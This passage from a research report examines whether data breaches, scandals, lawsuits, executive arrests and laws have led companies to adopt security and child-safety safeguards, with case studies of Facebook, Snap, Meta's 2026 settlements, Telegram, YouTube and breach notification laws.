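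The survey recorded costs on a twelve-step scale, from under £100 to £5 million or more. Each step up raised the odds of higher spending by about 27%. The effect seemed to depend on who found the breach. Each step raised the odds by about 69% when an outsider, such as a bank or a customer, found it, and by about 12% when the organisation found it itself. Shaikh and Siponen reason that a firm which learns of a breach from someone else also learns that its monitoring doesn't work. That makes sense, but the statistical support is weak. The estimate for the difference, −0.409, is less than twice its standard error of 0.240, and it rests on the answers of those 30 or so organisations.

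Differences in the severity of breaches can reconcile the British survey with the ransomware study. Ransomware serious enough for the victim to disclose is much worse than a typical phishing email. The average breach probably doesn't change a firm's security budget, but a severe one often does.

Firms can spend more after a breach without changing much. In *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment*, Wang, Peng and colleagues distinguish "failure learning", in which an organisation looks for improvements after something goes wrong, from "threat rigidity", in which it becomes more resistant to change. According to Hajizada and colleagues' summary of the results, breached firms showed both. They spent more on information technology overall but started fewer new projects. Replacing an insecure system is a new project, so some of these firms may have spent more on maintaining the systems that had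 been breached.

### Share prices and research budgets

Shareholders put little lasting pressure on breached firms. Tosun (2021), in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, examined 58 first announcements of security breaches at large US companies between 2004 and 2019. Investors sold heavily on the day of the announcement, and share prices fell the next day. Over the next one, three and five years, the breached companies' shares did no worse than those of similar companies.

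Even the brief fall in share prices may be less certain than earlier research suggested. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues estimated an average loss of about 0.9% for incidents from 2012 to 2022. Similar firms' shares tend to move together and swing more widely around bad news. After allowing for this, the researchers could no longer distinguish the average loss from zero, though they still could for data breaches, where it was 1.3%.

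Lenders may pay more attention to what happens after a breach. Jensen and Paine (2023), cited by Maréchal and colleagues, found that US local governments' technology spending rose over the two years after a ransomware attack, while the yields on their bonds gradually fell. Jensen and Paine argue that yields fell because the spending had reduced the risk of another attack.

Tosun found that breached companies spent less on research and development than similar companies for up to five years, and were less likely to pay dividends. Their spending on buildings and equipment didn't change significantly, and their chief executives were no more likely to lose their jobs. Rana, Singh and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a larger sample of 928 breach disclosures at 355 listed US firms. Research spending, which averaged 11% of sales across the sample, fell by about 3% of sales over the two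 to five years after a breach.

One explanation for the cuts in research spending is that breached firms save money in case things get worse. Garg (2020), in *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings*, found that they raised their cash from 23% of assets to almost 27%, and that the build-up lasted for up to three years. Rana and colleagues suggest that firms cut long-term investments to reassure customers and investors that they are concentrating on security and stability. Some of the money may have gone into security, but neither study of research spending measured that. At a software maker, cuts to research and development could also make products less secure, because that budget usually pays for the engineers who make them safer.

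The size of the fall in research spending is also less believable than its direction. Bianchi and Tosun, discussing an earlier version of the work in *Cyber-Attacks and Stock Market Activity*, called the link with research spending negative, "yet weakly" so. The estimates from Rana and colleagues imply that research spending at high-tech firms fell by about 16% of sales, which is more than the average firm in their sample spent on research.

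Breach victims also differ from other firms. *How data breaches inform company methods and policies*, a news article from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, reports that large firms and firms with high research spending are more likely to suffer repeated breaches. If attackers tend to hit firms whose research spending is unusually high, that spending would probably have fallen somewhat even without a breach.

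### Do rivals react?

A breach could also lead firms that weren't attacked to adopt safeguards. Investors seem to think that rivals are at risk too. Haislip, Kolev and colleagues (2019), in *The economic cost of cybersecurity breaches*, studied 353 breaches between 2010 and early 2018. Rivals might gain if customers left the breached firm, or lose if investors suspected them of having the same weaknesses. The losses outweighed the gains, and rivals' shares fell by about 0.13% over three days, or about $148 million per breach across an average of 33 rivals.

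The breached firms' own losses were mostly not statistically significant. The study included far more rivals than breached firms, which made small changes easier to detect among rivals, so this result doesn't show that rivals lose more. Rivals also paid higher audit fees in the year of the breach, so another firm's breach directly cost them money.

It is less clear whether rivals then improve their security. Garg found that they built up cash, as did the breached firm's suppliers and companies headquartered within 100 miles of it. Cash helps a company survive an attack but doesn't protect its customers' data. The same paper gives one example of a real change. In 2017 the credit reporting agency Equifax disclosed a breach that may have exposed data on more than 140 million people. The chief executive of FICO, a credit scoring company, said the breach had prompted FICO to hire a new chief information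 officer and invest more in security.

Some firms may simply copy each other. Hajizada and colleagues describe a study by Shao, Siponen and Liu (2020) in which information security managers in Finland tended towards a "let's follow others" strategy when choosing security products. Copying can quickly spread both good and useless safeguards.

It also complicates difference-in-differences. The comparison organisations in the ransomware study came from the same narrow industries as the victims, so they were the most likely to hear about the attacks and react. If they did, subtracting their change from the victims' change removed part of the effect. The four core categories show little sign of this, since the comparison group's average fell slightly.

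### Firms that buy security and firms that build it

Most of these studies measure how firms protect themselves by buying products or hiring staff. The ransomware victims came from a list of attacks on critical infrastructure, so probably few of them were technology companies. Tosun's sample is more relevant because 40% of its breached companies were in electronics, but the study covers budgets and share prices, not the security of what those companies sold.

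When a technology company's product is insecure, the harm often falls on its customers, and breach records may list only them. For the 2024 Snowflake thefts, a study based on breach announcements would probably count AT&T and Ticketmaster as the breached firms and look for changes in their hiring and spending, so it would miss Snowflake's change to its login defaults.

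## When have scandals and lawsuits made online platforms add protections?

Scandals have led online platforms to make changes within weeks, but usually to things that earned them little money. Lawsuits take years but can lead to bigger changes. The clearest example came in August 2026, when Meta settled with most US states in the middle of a trial and accepted a two-hour daily limit on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram.

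### Three scandals at Facebook

On 17 March 2018 the New York Times and the Observer reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained personal data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher, had collected the data through a personality quiz. About 300,000 people took the quiz, but at the time Facebook let outside apps collect data on their users' friends too. Facebook estimated that the quiz had collected data on up to 87 million people.

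On 4 April, 18 days after the reports, Facebook cut off much of the data that outside apps could request, such as the guest lists of events and the member lists of groups. It also switched off a tool for finding people by phone number or email address. These changes are an example of the fourth step on the scale, restricting a feature, though much of the burden fell on outside developers.

Facebook had already closed the hole that Kogan used before it introduced the new limits. It announced in 2014 that apps would lose access to friends' data, and it cut off existing apps a year later. The Guardian reported the leak in December 2015, and Facebook responded by banning Kogan's app and asking the people who held the data to delete it. The leak became a scandal in 2018, after Cambridge Analytica had worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign and a former employee, Christopher Wylie, had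 begun describing its methods.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, confirmed within nine days of the reports that it was investigating. Facebook had been under an FTC privacy order since 2012. In July 2019, 16 months after the reports, the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty and a new order that required Facebook to review the privacy risks of each new product before launch and cut off app developers who would not certify that they followed its rules. These checks belong on the third step, default protection. The FTC triggered them, and it acted because of the scandal. Meta was still paying for such data sharing in 2026. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), that year's settlement with the states includes a $459 million "Cambridge Settlement Amount".

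On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Fewer than 200 people watched it live, but others copied it, and Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the first day. On 14 May the company said it would bar people from livestreaming for a set period, such as 30 days, after a single serious breach of its rules. Previously it had taken down the offending post and blocked people only if they kept breaking the rules. The change also restricted a feature, but only mildly, because anyone with a clean record could still broadcast to the world instantly.

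Facebook faced pressure from governments as well as public outcry. In April 2019, Australia passed a law threatening platforms with fines of up to 10% of their annual turnover, and individuals with prison, for failing to remove such videos quickly. Facebook announced its new rule the day before a summit in Paris, where the leaders of New Zealand and France asked companies to sign a pledge against terrorist content. In 2017, after a man in Thailand broadcast the killing of his infant daughter, Facebook hired 3,000 more moderators but did not restrict livestreaming. The law and the summit may explain the stronger response in 2019, though the Christchurch attack also killed far more people.

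The third scandal began in March 2021, when BuzzFeed News revealed that Facebook was building a version of Instagram for children under 13. Campaigners objected, and 44 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, asked the company in May to drop it, but Facebook continued. On 14 September the Wall Street Journal published internal research in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The documents came from Frances Haugen, a former product manager who identified herself publicly in October. Instagram paused the children's version 13 days after the article and had still not released it three years later.

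Halting development is the fifth step, and the timing suggests that the company took it because of the leaked research, after six months of objections had not persuaded it to. A Senate hearing was also due three days after the pause. But a company loses no users by halting a product it hasn't released, and this one did less for the teenagers already on Instagram. In December 2021, the day before the head of Instagram testified to the Senate, it introduced one user tool, break reminders that users had to switch on, and promised another, parental controls, for the following spring.

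### How a lawsuit can move a company

People who sue over an injury usually rely on tort law, which lets them claim compensation from whoever wrongfully hurt them. Most claims allege negligence, meaning the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that a company owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who are not its customers.

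In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, expressed reasonable care as a formula in a case about a barge that had broken loose. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that a $1 million redesign would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so leaving out the redesign is negligent. Courts seldom calculate like this, but the formula helps explain what the two sides argue about, especially what the company knew about P.

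A company is usually not liable for harm it could not have foreseen, including harm that a third party caused by misusing its product. Earlier accidents, outside warnings and the company's own research therefore weaken its defence. Judges have some freedom in deciding what was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "a somewhat nebulous and pliable concept" and note that US states have disagreed about whether gun makers are liable for shootings.

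What a company knew usually comes out in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery can make a company produce the kind of research that Haugen leaked. Former employees can also testify about what the company knew. At Meta's trial against the states in August 2026, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, said the company took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 (Fortune, 2026). But the risk of discovery may discourage companies from studying harms, since they could have to disclose the results.

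If the company loses, it may owe compensation for the injury, plus punitive damages if it behaved badly enough. A government suing under a consumer protection law can instead ask for a penalty for each violation. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Most cases settle before a ruling, and the parties can agree to product changes that a court might have no power to order. Injured people generally settle for money, so the settlements that change products have mostly come from government lawsuits.

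In theory, liability makes companies look for dangers before release, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* makes that argument for applying it to AI. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a judgment can come years or even decades after the claim, and that victims may struggle to prove what caused their injury. A company also can't pay more than it has, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm is large enough to bankrupt it. They add that slow litigation can also put pressure on a company, because defending a case for years is expensive. US platforms rarely faced even that pressure, because judges dismissed most claims at the start.

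### Section 230 and the speed filter

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. A newspaper can be liable for a defamatory letter it prints, but under Section 230 a website is not treated as the publisher of what its users post. Courts soon applied this rule to far more than defamation. Judges could dismiss lawsuits over users' posts before discovery, which left the plaintiffs without damages or documents from the companies.

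This protection from liability extended even to a claim that MySpace, the largest social network of the mid-2000s, had failed to check users' ages. A girl joined at 13 by claiming to be 18, and the next year a man she met through the site sexually assaulted her. Her family sued, but in May 2008 a federal appeals court rejected the claim, holding that it was really about MySpace's role in publishing messages between users.

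After about two years of pressure and threats to sue, the attorneys general of 49 states and the District of Columbia reached an agreement with MySpace in January 2008. The company made the profiles of 16- and 17-year-olds private by default and made it harder for adults to contact younger users. Texas refused to sign because the agreement didn't require age verification. The attorneys general had leverage because they could investigate MySpace and challenge its own claims about safety, which Section 230 does not protect in the same way as users' posts. Facebook signed a similar agreement in May, but private profiles by default for older teenagers did not become an industry norm. Instagram did not adopt them for 16- and 17-year-olds until 2024.

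A lawsuit over a car crash led to the first important way around Section 230. In May 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree after reaching 123 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that printed the user's speed on a photo. Many users believed that Snap, the app's maker, rewarded them for passing 100 miles an hour. The parents of two of the men sued Snap, but a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

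On 4 May 2021 an appeals court revived the parents' lawsuit in *Lemmon v. Snap*. The parents argued that Snap, like any manufacturer, had a duty not to design an unreasonably dangerous product. Snap could have met that duty by removing the filter, without monitoring or removing anything users had posted. It removed the filter in June, about six weeks after the ruling and four years after the crash.

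Snap apparently removed the filter because of the prospect of discovery and a jury trial, before any court had found it liable. Another lawsuit, over a crash in Georgia, had been in the courts since 2016 without getting Snap to remove it. The ruling very likely prompted the removal, although Snap said that hardly anyone used the filter and that it had already disabled it at driving speeds. If so, the company gave up almost nothing by removing it.

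Lawyers for other families then used the same reasoning to sue over features that make more money: infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts to the bottom of a page, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. Platforms designed these features themselves, so a claim about them doesn't have to mention any user's post. Critics reply that an endless feed of dull posts would harm nobody, so the claim is really about content. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand What* (2026) warned against celebrating the verdicts, though the site has long criticised Meta.

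### Changes while the lawsuits were pending

Dozens of states sued Meta on 24 October 2023, after an investigation they had opened in the weeks after Haugen's disclosures. In September 2024, Instagram began moving users under 18 into Teen Accounts, which are private by default and limit who can message a teenager. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta later extended Teen Accounts to Facebook and Messenger. Digital Watch's *Meta rolls out restricted teen accounts across platforms* describes a prompt to log off after an hour and a "Quiet mode" overnight.

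The lawsuit probably contributed to Teen Accounts, which are a default protection, but Congress was also close to acting. The Senate had passed a child safety bill in July 2024, and a House committee was due to consider it the day after Instagram's announcement. Without Meta's internal plans, we can't tell which pressure led Meta to choose that date.

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, also faced two pressures at once. Louisiana sued it in August 2025 for failing to protect children from predators, and about three weeks later the company said it would check the age of everyone who used its chat. Kentucky and Texas sued that autumn. By January 2026, about five months after the Louisiana lawsuit, Roblox was requiring users worldwide to pass an age check, usually a face scan, before they could chat.

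However, Roblox had also made commitments to Australia's online safety regulator in September 2025, which it had to meet by the end of the year. It introduced the compulsory checks in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands in December, a month earlier than in other countries. The regulator's deadline explains that timing better than the American lawsuits do. But Roblox could have limited the checks to a few countries, as Poki limited its privacy changes to Britain. Extending them to the United States suggests that the lawsuits mattered too.

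### The trials of 2026

Two juries reached verdicts against Meta on consecutive days in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a young woman had sued over harm to her mental health. The jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and had failed to warn users, and it awarded $6 million, according to Scientific American. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Meta takes in $6 million from advertising in about 13 minutes, based on second-quarter revenue reported by PPC Land. The case mattered mostly as a test of how juries would view thousands of similar claims.

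The other verdict came in Santa Fe, where New Mexico had sued Meta in December 2023. The jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) explains that the penalty came to $375 million, at the maximum of $5,000 per violation. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial without a jury, and on 6 August ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, a legal category better known from pollution cases. He ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, mainly for treating young people. IAPP's *A view from DC* compares this payment to funding an environmental clean-up, whereas the jury's penalty punished past conduct.

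Biedscheid also ordered changes to the products, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 and a ban on messages to children from adults they aren't connected with. The order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

The judge refused to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay, which the state had requested. He reasoned that making Meta change features the whole industry uses would put it at an unreasonable disadvantage, and might conflict with Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund to Abate*). Section 230 had not protected Meta from liability, but it still limited what the judge was willing to order.

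The states' own trial opened in federal court in Oakland on 18 August. It tested the claims of four states, including California (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms to*). Meta settled with 47 states during the trial's second week, and a judge made the terms binding on 26 August. Meta denied liability. Its payments could reach about $17 billion over ten years. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use in $18B* (2026) reports that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

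The judgment turns some of the milder settings in Teen Accounts into blocks:

| Feature | Teen Accounts before the settlement | Under the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Prompt to log off after an hour | Block after two hours across both apps, unless a parent lifts it |
| Night | Quiet mode | Block from midnight to 6am, unless a parent lifts it |
| Counts of likes | Visible | Hidden, unless a parent agrees to show them |
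| Autoplay | On | On, unless the teenager or a parent turns it off |
| Feed | Chosen by Meta's algorithm | The same, unless the teenager or a parent chooses posts in date order |

The first three changes are default protections, and the two time limits also restrict the product itself. Videos of at least 22 minutes and messaging do not count towards the two-hour limit. The last two changes are user tools for autoplay and the personalised feed, which had been central to the case that the apps were addictive.

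There is strong evidence that the trial caused the settlement. PPC Land notes that the two sides had negotiated for more than two years but agreed only once witnesses were testifying. The March verdicts had shown Meta that juries might side against it, and Biedscheid's order came less than three weeks before the agreement. The trial does not explain every term. Meta had begun some of the changes the previous year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the agreement also commits it to keep existing protections, such as private accounts.

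Most of the changes are not yet due, according to deadlines that PPC Land calculated from the agreement. Meta must introduce the compulsory pauses and the option of an unpersonalised feed by late December 2026. The main product changes are due by late February 2027, and a new system for estimating ages by August. If Meta meets the February deadline, the main changes will arrive about six months after the trial began and more than three years after the lawsuit was filed. An independent auditor will check compliance, but the time limits bind Meta for only five years unless its rivals adopt similar ones.

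That condition addresses Biedscheid's worry that a limit on one company sends its users to another. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt equivalent limits, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app and the night block runs from 10pm to 7am. Meta (2026) urges TikTok and YouTube to join, although Meta would then owe the states about $5 billion more if its most profitable rivals paid comparable sums. The rivals would lose both money and teenagers' time by joining, so Meta's appeal seems unlikely to persuade them unless they are sued too.

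The guaranteed payments, about $1.2 billion a year, are less than Meta earns from advertising in two days. The time limits may well cost it more. Private lawsuits continue because the settlement did not cover them, but Meta and other platforms have avoided another verdict by settling. Meta settled with a teenager during a second Los Angeles trial in October, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026) reported a further settlement on 2 November. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) reported that TikTok and Alphabet, which owns YouTube, had also settled.

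### Arresting the person in charge

Executives can personally face criminal charges, whereas lawsuits against companies cost shareholders money. On 24 August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder and chief executive of the messaging app Telegram, at an airport near Paris. Magistrates charged him with complicity in crimes that users had committed through the app, and with refusing to give information to the authorities. He had to post bail of €5 million and stay in France.

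Telegram had been known for ignoring governments. Within two weeks of the arrest, it removed People Nearby, a feature for finding strangers in the area. On 23 September, 30 days after the arrest, it said it would give the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Its earlier policy had mentioned only terrorism suspects.

Telegram reported meeting 14 data requests from US authorities in the first nine months of 2024 and 900 over the full year. The increase suggests that its practice changed, although Durov said that little had changed because Telegram had been able to disclose such data since 2018. Some of the increase may reflect police sending more requests once they expected an answer. The arrest is still very likely the trigger, since Telegram had resisted years of criticism and then changed within a month of the arrest.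 Whether disclosure protects people depends on which government is asking, because both dissidents and criminals use Telegram.

An arrest in Brazil had no such effect. In March 2016 police detained Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice-president for Latin America, because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not supplied messages for a drug investigation. A judge released him the next day. A month later WhatsApp finished encrypting all its users' messages, so it could not read them even if a court asked. Dzodan did not run WhatsApp, whereas Durov controlled Telegram. With only two cases the evidence is limited, but it suggests that personal liability works best when the person liable has the power to change the product.

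The FTC's milder 2019 order required Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify every quarter that the company was complying. A false certification could bring personal penalties. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, in part because it did not hold Zuckerberg responsible for what had already happened.

### Has outcry alone been enough?

Facebook's Beacon drew a public outcry and then a lawsuit, so the effects of the two can be compared. Beacon, launched in November 2007, told users' friends what they had bought on other websites. Tens of thousands of people signed a petition, and within about three weeks Facebook began asking for consent before it published a purchase. Some advertisers had also pulled back, which added to the pressure. A class action followed in August 2008, and in September 2009 Facebook agreed to shut Beacon down as part of the settlement.

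The last column of the table lists what else was pressing on each company at the time.

| Main pressure | Change | Lag | Step | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcry over Beacon, 2007 | Consent before publishing purchases | 3 weeks | 3 | Advertisers pulling back |
| Cambridge Analytica reports, 2018 | Limits on outside apps | 18 days | 4 | FTC investigation, new EU privacy law |
| Christchurch attack, 2019 | Livestreaming bans after one serious breach | 2 months | 4 | Australian law, Paris summit |
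| Haugen's documents, 2021 | Instagram for children paused | 13 days | 5 | Attorneys general, Senate hearing |
| Threats from attorneys general, from 2006 | MySpace profiles private at 16 and 17 | About 2 years | 3 | Press coverage of predators |
| *Lemmon v. Snap* ruling, 2021 | Speed filter removed | 6 weeks | 4 | Georgia lawsuit |
| States' lawsuit against Meta, 2023 | Teen Accounts | 11 months | 3 | Child safety bill in Congress |
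| Louisiana's lawsuit against Roblox, 2025 | Age checks for chat | 5 months | 4 | Australian regulator |
| States' trial against Meta, 2026 | Time limits for teenagers | 6 months, if on schedule | 3 and 4 | March verdicts, New Mexico order |
| Durov's arrest, 2024 | People Nearby removed, then more data for police | 2 weeks, then 30 days | 4 | Little |

Every scandal in the table led companies to do more than issue statements and add user tools, but never through public outcry alone. Snap's removal of Solar System, a feature that ranked friends, comes closer to being an exception, because it soon followed a newspaper report and no law or lawsuit targeted that feature, though the ranking was only a minor extra.

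Public anger alone can probably make a platform drop a feature like that, or a product it hasn't launched. There is little sign that it can make a platform drop a feature that brings in much of its revenue. Even a jury's finding of negligence has not yet done that, since infinite scroll and autoplay will still be on by default for teenagers when Meta's new limits arrive in 2027.

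## When do laws and regulators produce safeguards?

Unlike a lawsuit, which makes one company answer for harm it has already done, a law can require a whole industry to change by a set date. Some laws have worked quickly. The biggest platforms announced more child-safety changes in 2021, when the UK's children's code took full effect, than in any other year from 2017 to 2024. Breach notification laws, which require companies to tell people when their personal data has leaked, now cover every US state but seem to have improved security only a little.

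### Counting child-safety changes

The two main studies of what platforms changed are both by Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner of the ICO, which wrote the children's code. The first is the count of announcements by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap from 2017 to early 2024, taken from the companies' blog posts, press releases and policy updates. Wood included any change to a service's design, operation or governance that the company meant to improve children's privacy or safety, and he counted each change separately when one press release announced several.

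Of the 128 entries, 63 were default protections and 37 were user tools. Another 21 gave children or parents information, and seven improved support, such as ways to report another user. Meta accounted for 61 entries and Snap for 11. The peak year was 2021, with 42 entries, 25 of them default protections.

The total number of announced changes is weak evidence of what caused them. The companies chose what to announce, and some told Wood's team about major changes they had never made public, so a rise in the count could partly reflect more publicity. The shift in the type of change is better evidence. Before 2021 the companies mostly added user tools, and they turned to defaults in the year the code began to require them.

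The total is an even weaker measure of safety, because it counts a minor policy update the same as making every young teenager's account private. It also doesn't measure how many children avoid the new settings by registering as adults, or whether those who keep the settings come to less harm.

The second study covers 2024 to 2026 and extends to games and other services. It recorded 108 changes across 70 platforms, according to the summary in 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026). Only five platforms answered Wood's requests for information, and several large ones said they lacked the resources to reply. The two studies' totals can't show whether change sped up or slowed down, because the second study looked at far more platforms over a much shorter period.

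LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) says that user tools, such as parental controls, had become the largest category of safety changes at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, while default protections were still the largest category at the other platforms.

The shift at the four largest companies has two plausible explanations. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests that the companies had already built their main defaults and were now focusing on changes that are easy to announce and hard to verify. A company can make accounts private by default only once, so a fall in new defaults doesn't mean that it withdrew the old ones. In *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children*, the 5Rights Foundation instead blames weak enforcement, which it says let the companies keep their most profitable defaults. Counting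 announcements can't show which explanation is right, and both could be.

The second study has better evidence that the law led platforms to adopt one safeguard, age checks. Of the 70 platforms, 46 had some way of checking or estimating users' ages, and many cited the UK's Online Safety Act as the reason. However, Posos Devrani reports a survey by Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, in which almost half of children thought the checks were easy to get around and about a third said they had done so.

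### Laws that require only a warning

California passed the first breach notification law in September 2002. The bill was already before the legislature when hackers broke into a data centre that held information about state officials, including legislators. The centre's managers took two months to tell the officials, and the Senate then quickly passed the bill without opposition. By 2018 every other state had a similar law.

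Breach notification laws generally require companies to disclose data breaches but don't specify how to protect the data. Legislators expected that the fear of losing customers or facing lawsuits would make companies invest in security.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) tested this by looking at how promptly companies updated the software that runs their websites. Most websites reveal which version they use, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of web pages, had stored that information for 213,810 US companies. Murciano-Goroff calculated how many months old each company's version was, then used difference-in-differences to compare companies based in California with those elsewhere.

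The comparison used only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants and nursing homes, because a national retailer based in Ohio would also have had Californian customers and would have had to obey the law. The main result comes from about 15,000 of these businesses, which ran the free server software Apache. The law made the Californian companies' software 1.8% to 2.8% newer, a gain of 10 to 15 days given that the average version was about a year and a half old. There was no significant effect among users of Microsoft's IIS, but the data showed only major versions of IIS and would have missed most security patches.

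All the affected companies were in California, so something else specific to the state in those years could explain such a small difference. Even if the law caused it, the benefit was slight. Murciano-Goroff found that companies with older software were more likely to be hacked, and the estimates imply that doubling the software's age was associated with about 12% higher odds. On that basis, software 2% or 3% newer would lower the odds by less than 1%.

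A security flaw had a much more visible effect on the same companies. When news of a serious bug in Apache broke in mid-2002, the companies had one specific problem to fix and a patch for it. So many of them updated that the average age of their software dropped sharply, and Murciano-Goroff had to start the comparison after the drop.

### Do customers punish a breached company?

If customers don't leave after a breach, a company has less reason to fear having to announce one. In September 2014 Home Depot, the largest US home improvement chain, disclosed that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers from its tills. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, obtained debit card sales at 302 of its stores for the 20 weeks around the disclosure. They compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main rival, with the other 114, because angry customers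 could easily switch only if a Lowe's was nearby.

The estimates show no sign that customers switched. The estimate for store visits is precise enough to make a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The estimate for sales is less precise and does not rule out a fall of up to 16%.

The design would miss customers who bought less overall, because they would have reduced sales at both groups of stores. It also tests the law imperfectly, because the journalist Brian Krebs reported the breach before Home Depot did. Hydari and colleagues cite a study of another retailer, where customers spent less through the breached sales channel, but some moved to the retailer's other channel and the effect faded. Breached companies' share prices also recover.

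### Did breaches become rarer?

Two studies reached different conclusions about whether breach notification laws reduce breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, counted recorded breaches in each state and the District of Columbia for each year from 2005 to 2019. They compared states that had passed a law with those that had not yet passed one, and found no significant fall in the number of breaches or of records exposed. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (MIS Quarterly), followed individual firms and found a significant fall in breaches after the laws took effect.

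The results conflict less than they seem to. Vaaler and Greenwood's estimates are too imprecise to show that the laws' effect was close to zero, although they call them "precisely estimated nulls". They estimate that the number of breaches fell by about 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 24% to a rise of 21%. For exposed records, they treated any change below 36% of a standard deviation as too small to matter, and that would include a cut of four-fifths in the number of records exposed.

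Three features of the state data could also hide a real improvement:

- The laws protect a state's residents, wherever the company is based. Once California had a law, a company in Texas with Californian customers had to follow it, so many firms in the comparison states were already under pressure.
- The records start in 2005, by which time 12 states had laws or were passing them. Those states can't help to show what changed.
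- Notification laws bring more breaches to light. If breaches become rarer but a larger share of them reach the public record, the recorded number may not fall.

Vaaler and Greenwood checked for some of these problems, for example by excluding the largest companies and breaches reported by state attorneys general, and still found no effect. But smaller companies can also have customers in other states.

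Kim and colleagues found the largest falls among firms that relied heavily on sensitive customer data or held more digital assets. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with technology expertise and to fix weaknesses in their computer controls. Listed US companies must report such weaknesses, so the sample probably consists of listed companies, which have more to lose from bad publicity than a local clinic does.

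Most likely, the laws improved security somewhat at companies with a lot of data and a reputation to protect, and statewide totals are too coarse to show it. Murciano-Goroff's report that companies with more than 250 employees responded most would fit this, but the published estimates conflict. The estimated effect at smaller companies is 0.49 months, more than the 0.33-month average for companies of all sizes.

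### Provisions that did more

Some breach notification laws reward encryption. In many states, a company that loses encrypted data doesn't have to notify anyone. Murciano-Goroff reports that Miller and Tucker (2011) found hospitals encrypted more of their data in states with such an exemption. The exemption gives managers a clear reason to pay for encryption, because it spares the company the embarrassment of notifying people about a loss.

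The exemption got hospitals to adopt encryption, but it did not clearly produce the result legislators wanted, since the hospitals that encrypted did not report fewer data losses. Encryption protects a stolen file from an outsider but does little against an employee who has the password. It can also make staff less careful with laptops.

Who receives the notice also seems to matter. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2022) found that requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%, while basic duties to tell customers and rights to sue had only small effects. Regulators can investigate a company that keeps having breaches, which few customers can do. But Kesari measured identity theft, not companies' security, so the drop may partly reflect regulators' warnings to the public.

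### YouTube and children's data

A law can also go unused for years until a regulator enforces it. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites aimed at children to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from anyone under 13. Since 2013, the FTC's rules under the act have covered the cookies that advertisers use to track people across websites. YouTube used such cookies on channels of nursery rhymes and toy reviews. It said that it was a service for general audiences and that its terms barred children under 13, but it promoted its popularity with children to toy companies.

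Campaign groups complained to the FTC in April 2018. In September 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims by the FTC and the state of New York, and to create a system for channel owners to label videos made for children. In January 2020 YouTube turned off personalised adverts and comments on those videos.

The settlement almost certainly triggered these changes. YouTube announced them the same day, and the rule on cookies had been in force for six years without producing them. The penalty probably mattered less than the order, since $170 million was only about four days of YouTube's advertising revenue that year. The order created specific duties, and Google would have faced further penalties for breaking them.

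The safeguard depends on channel owners labelling their videos correctly, and some have not. In 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million after the FTC alleged that the company had failed to label some children's videos as such.

### Waymo's freeway ban

The FTC took 17 months to go from a complaint to a settlement. California's Department of Motor Vehicles could act much faster against Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, because Waymo needs the department's permit to operate.

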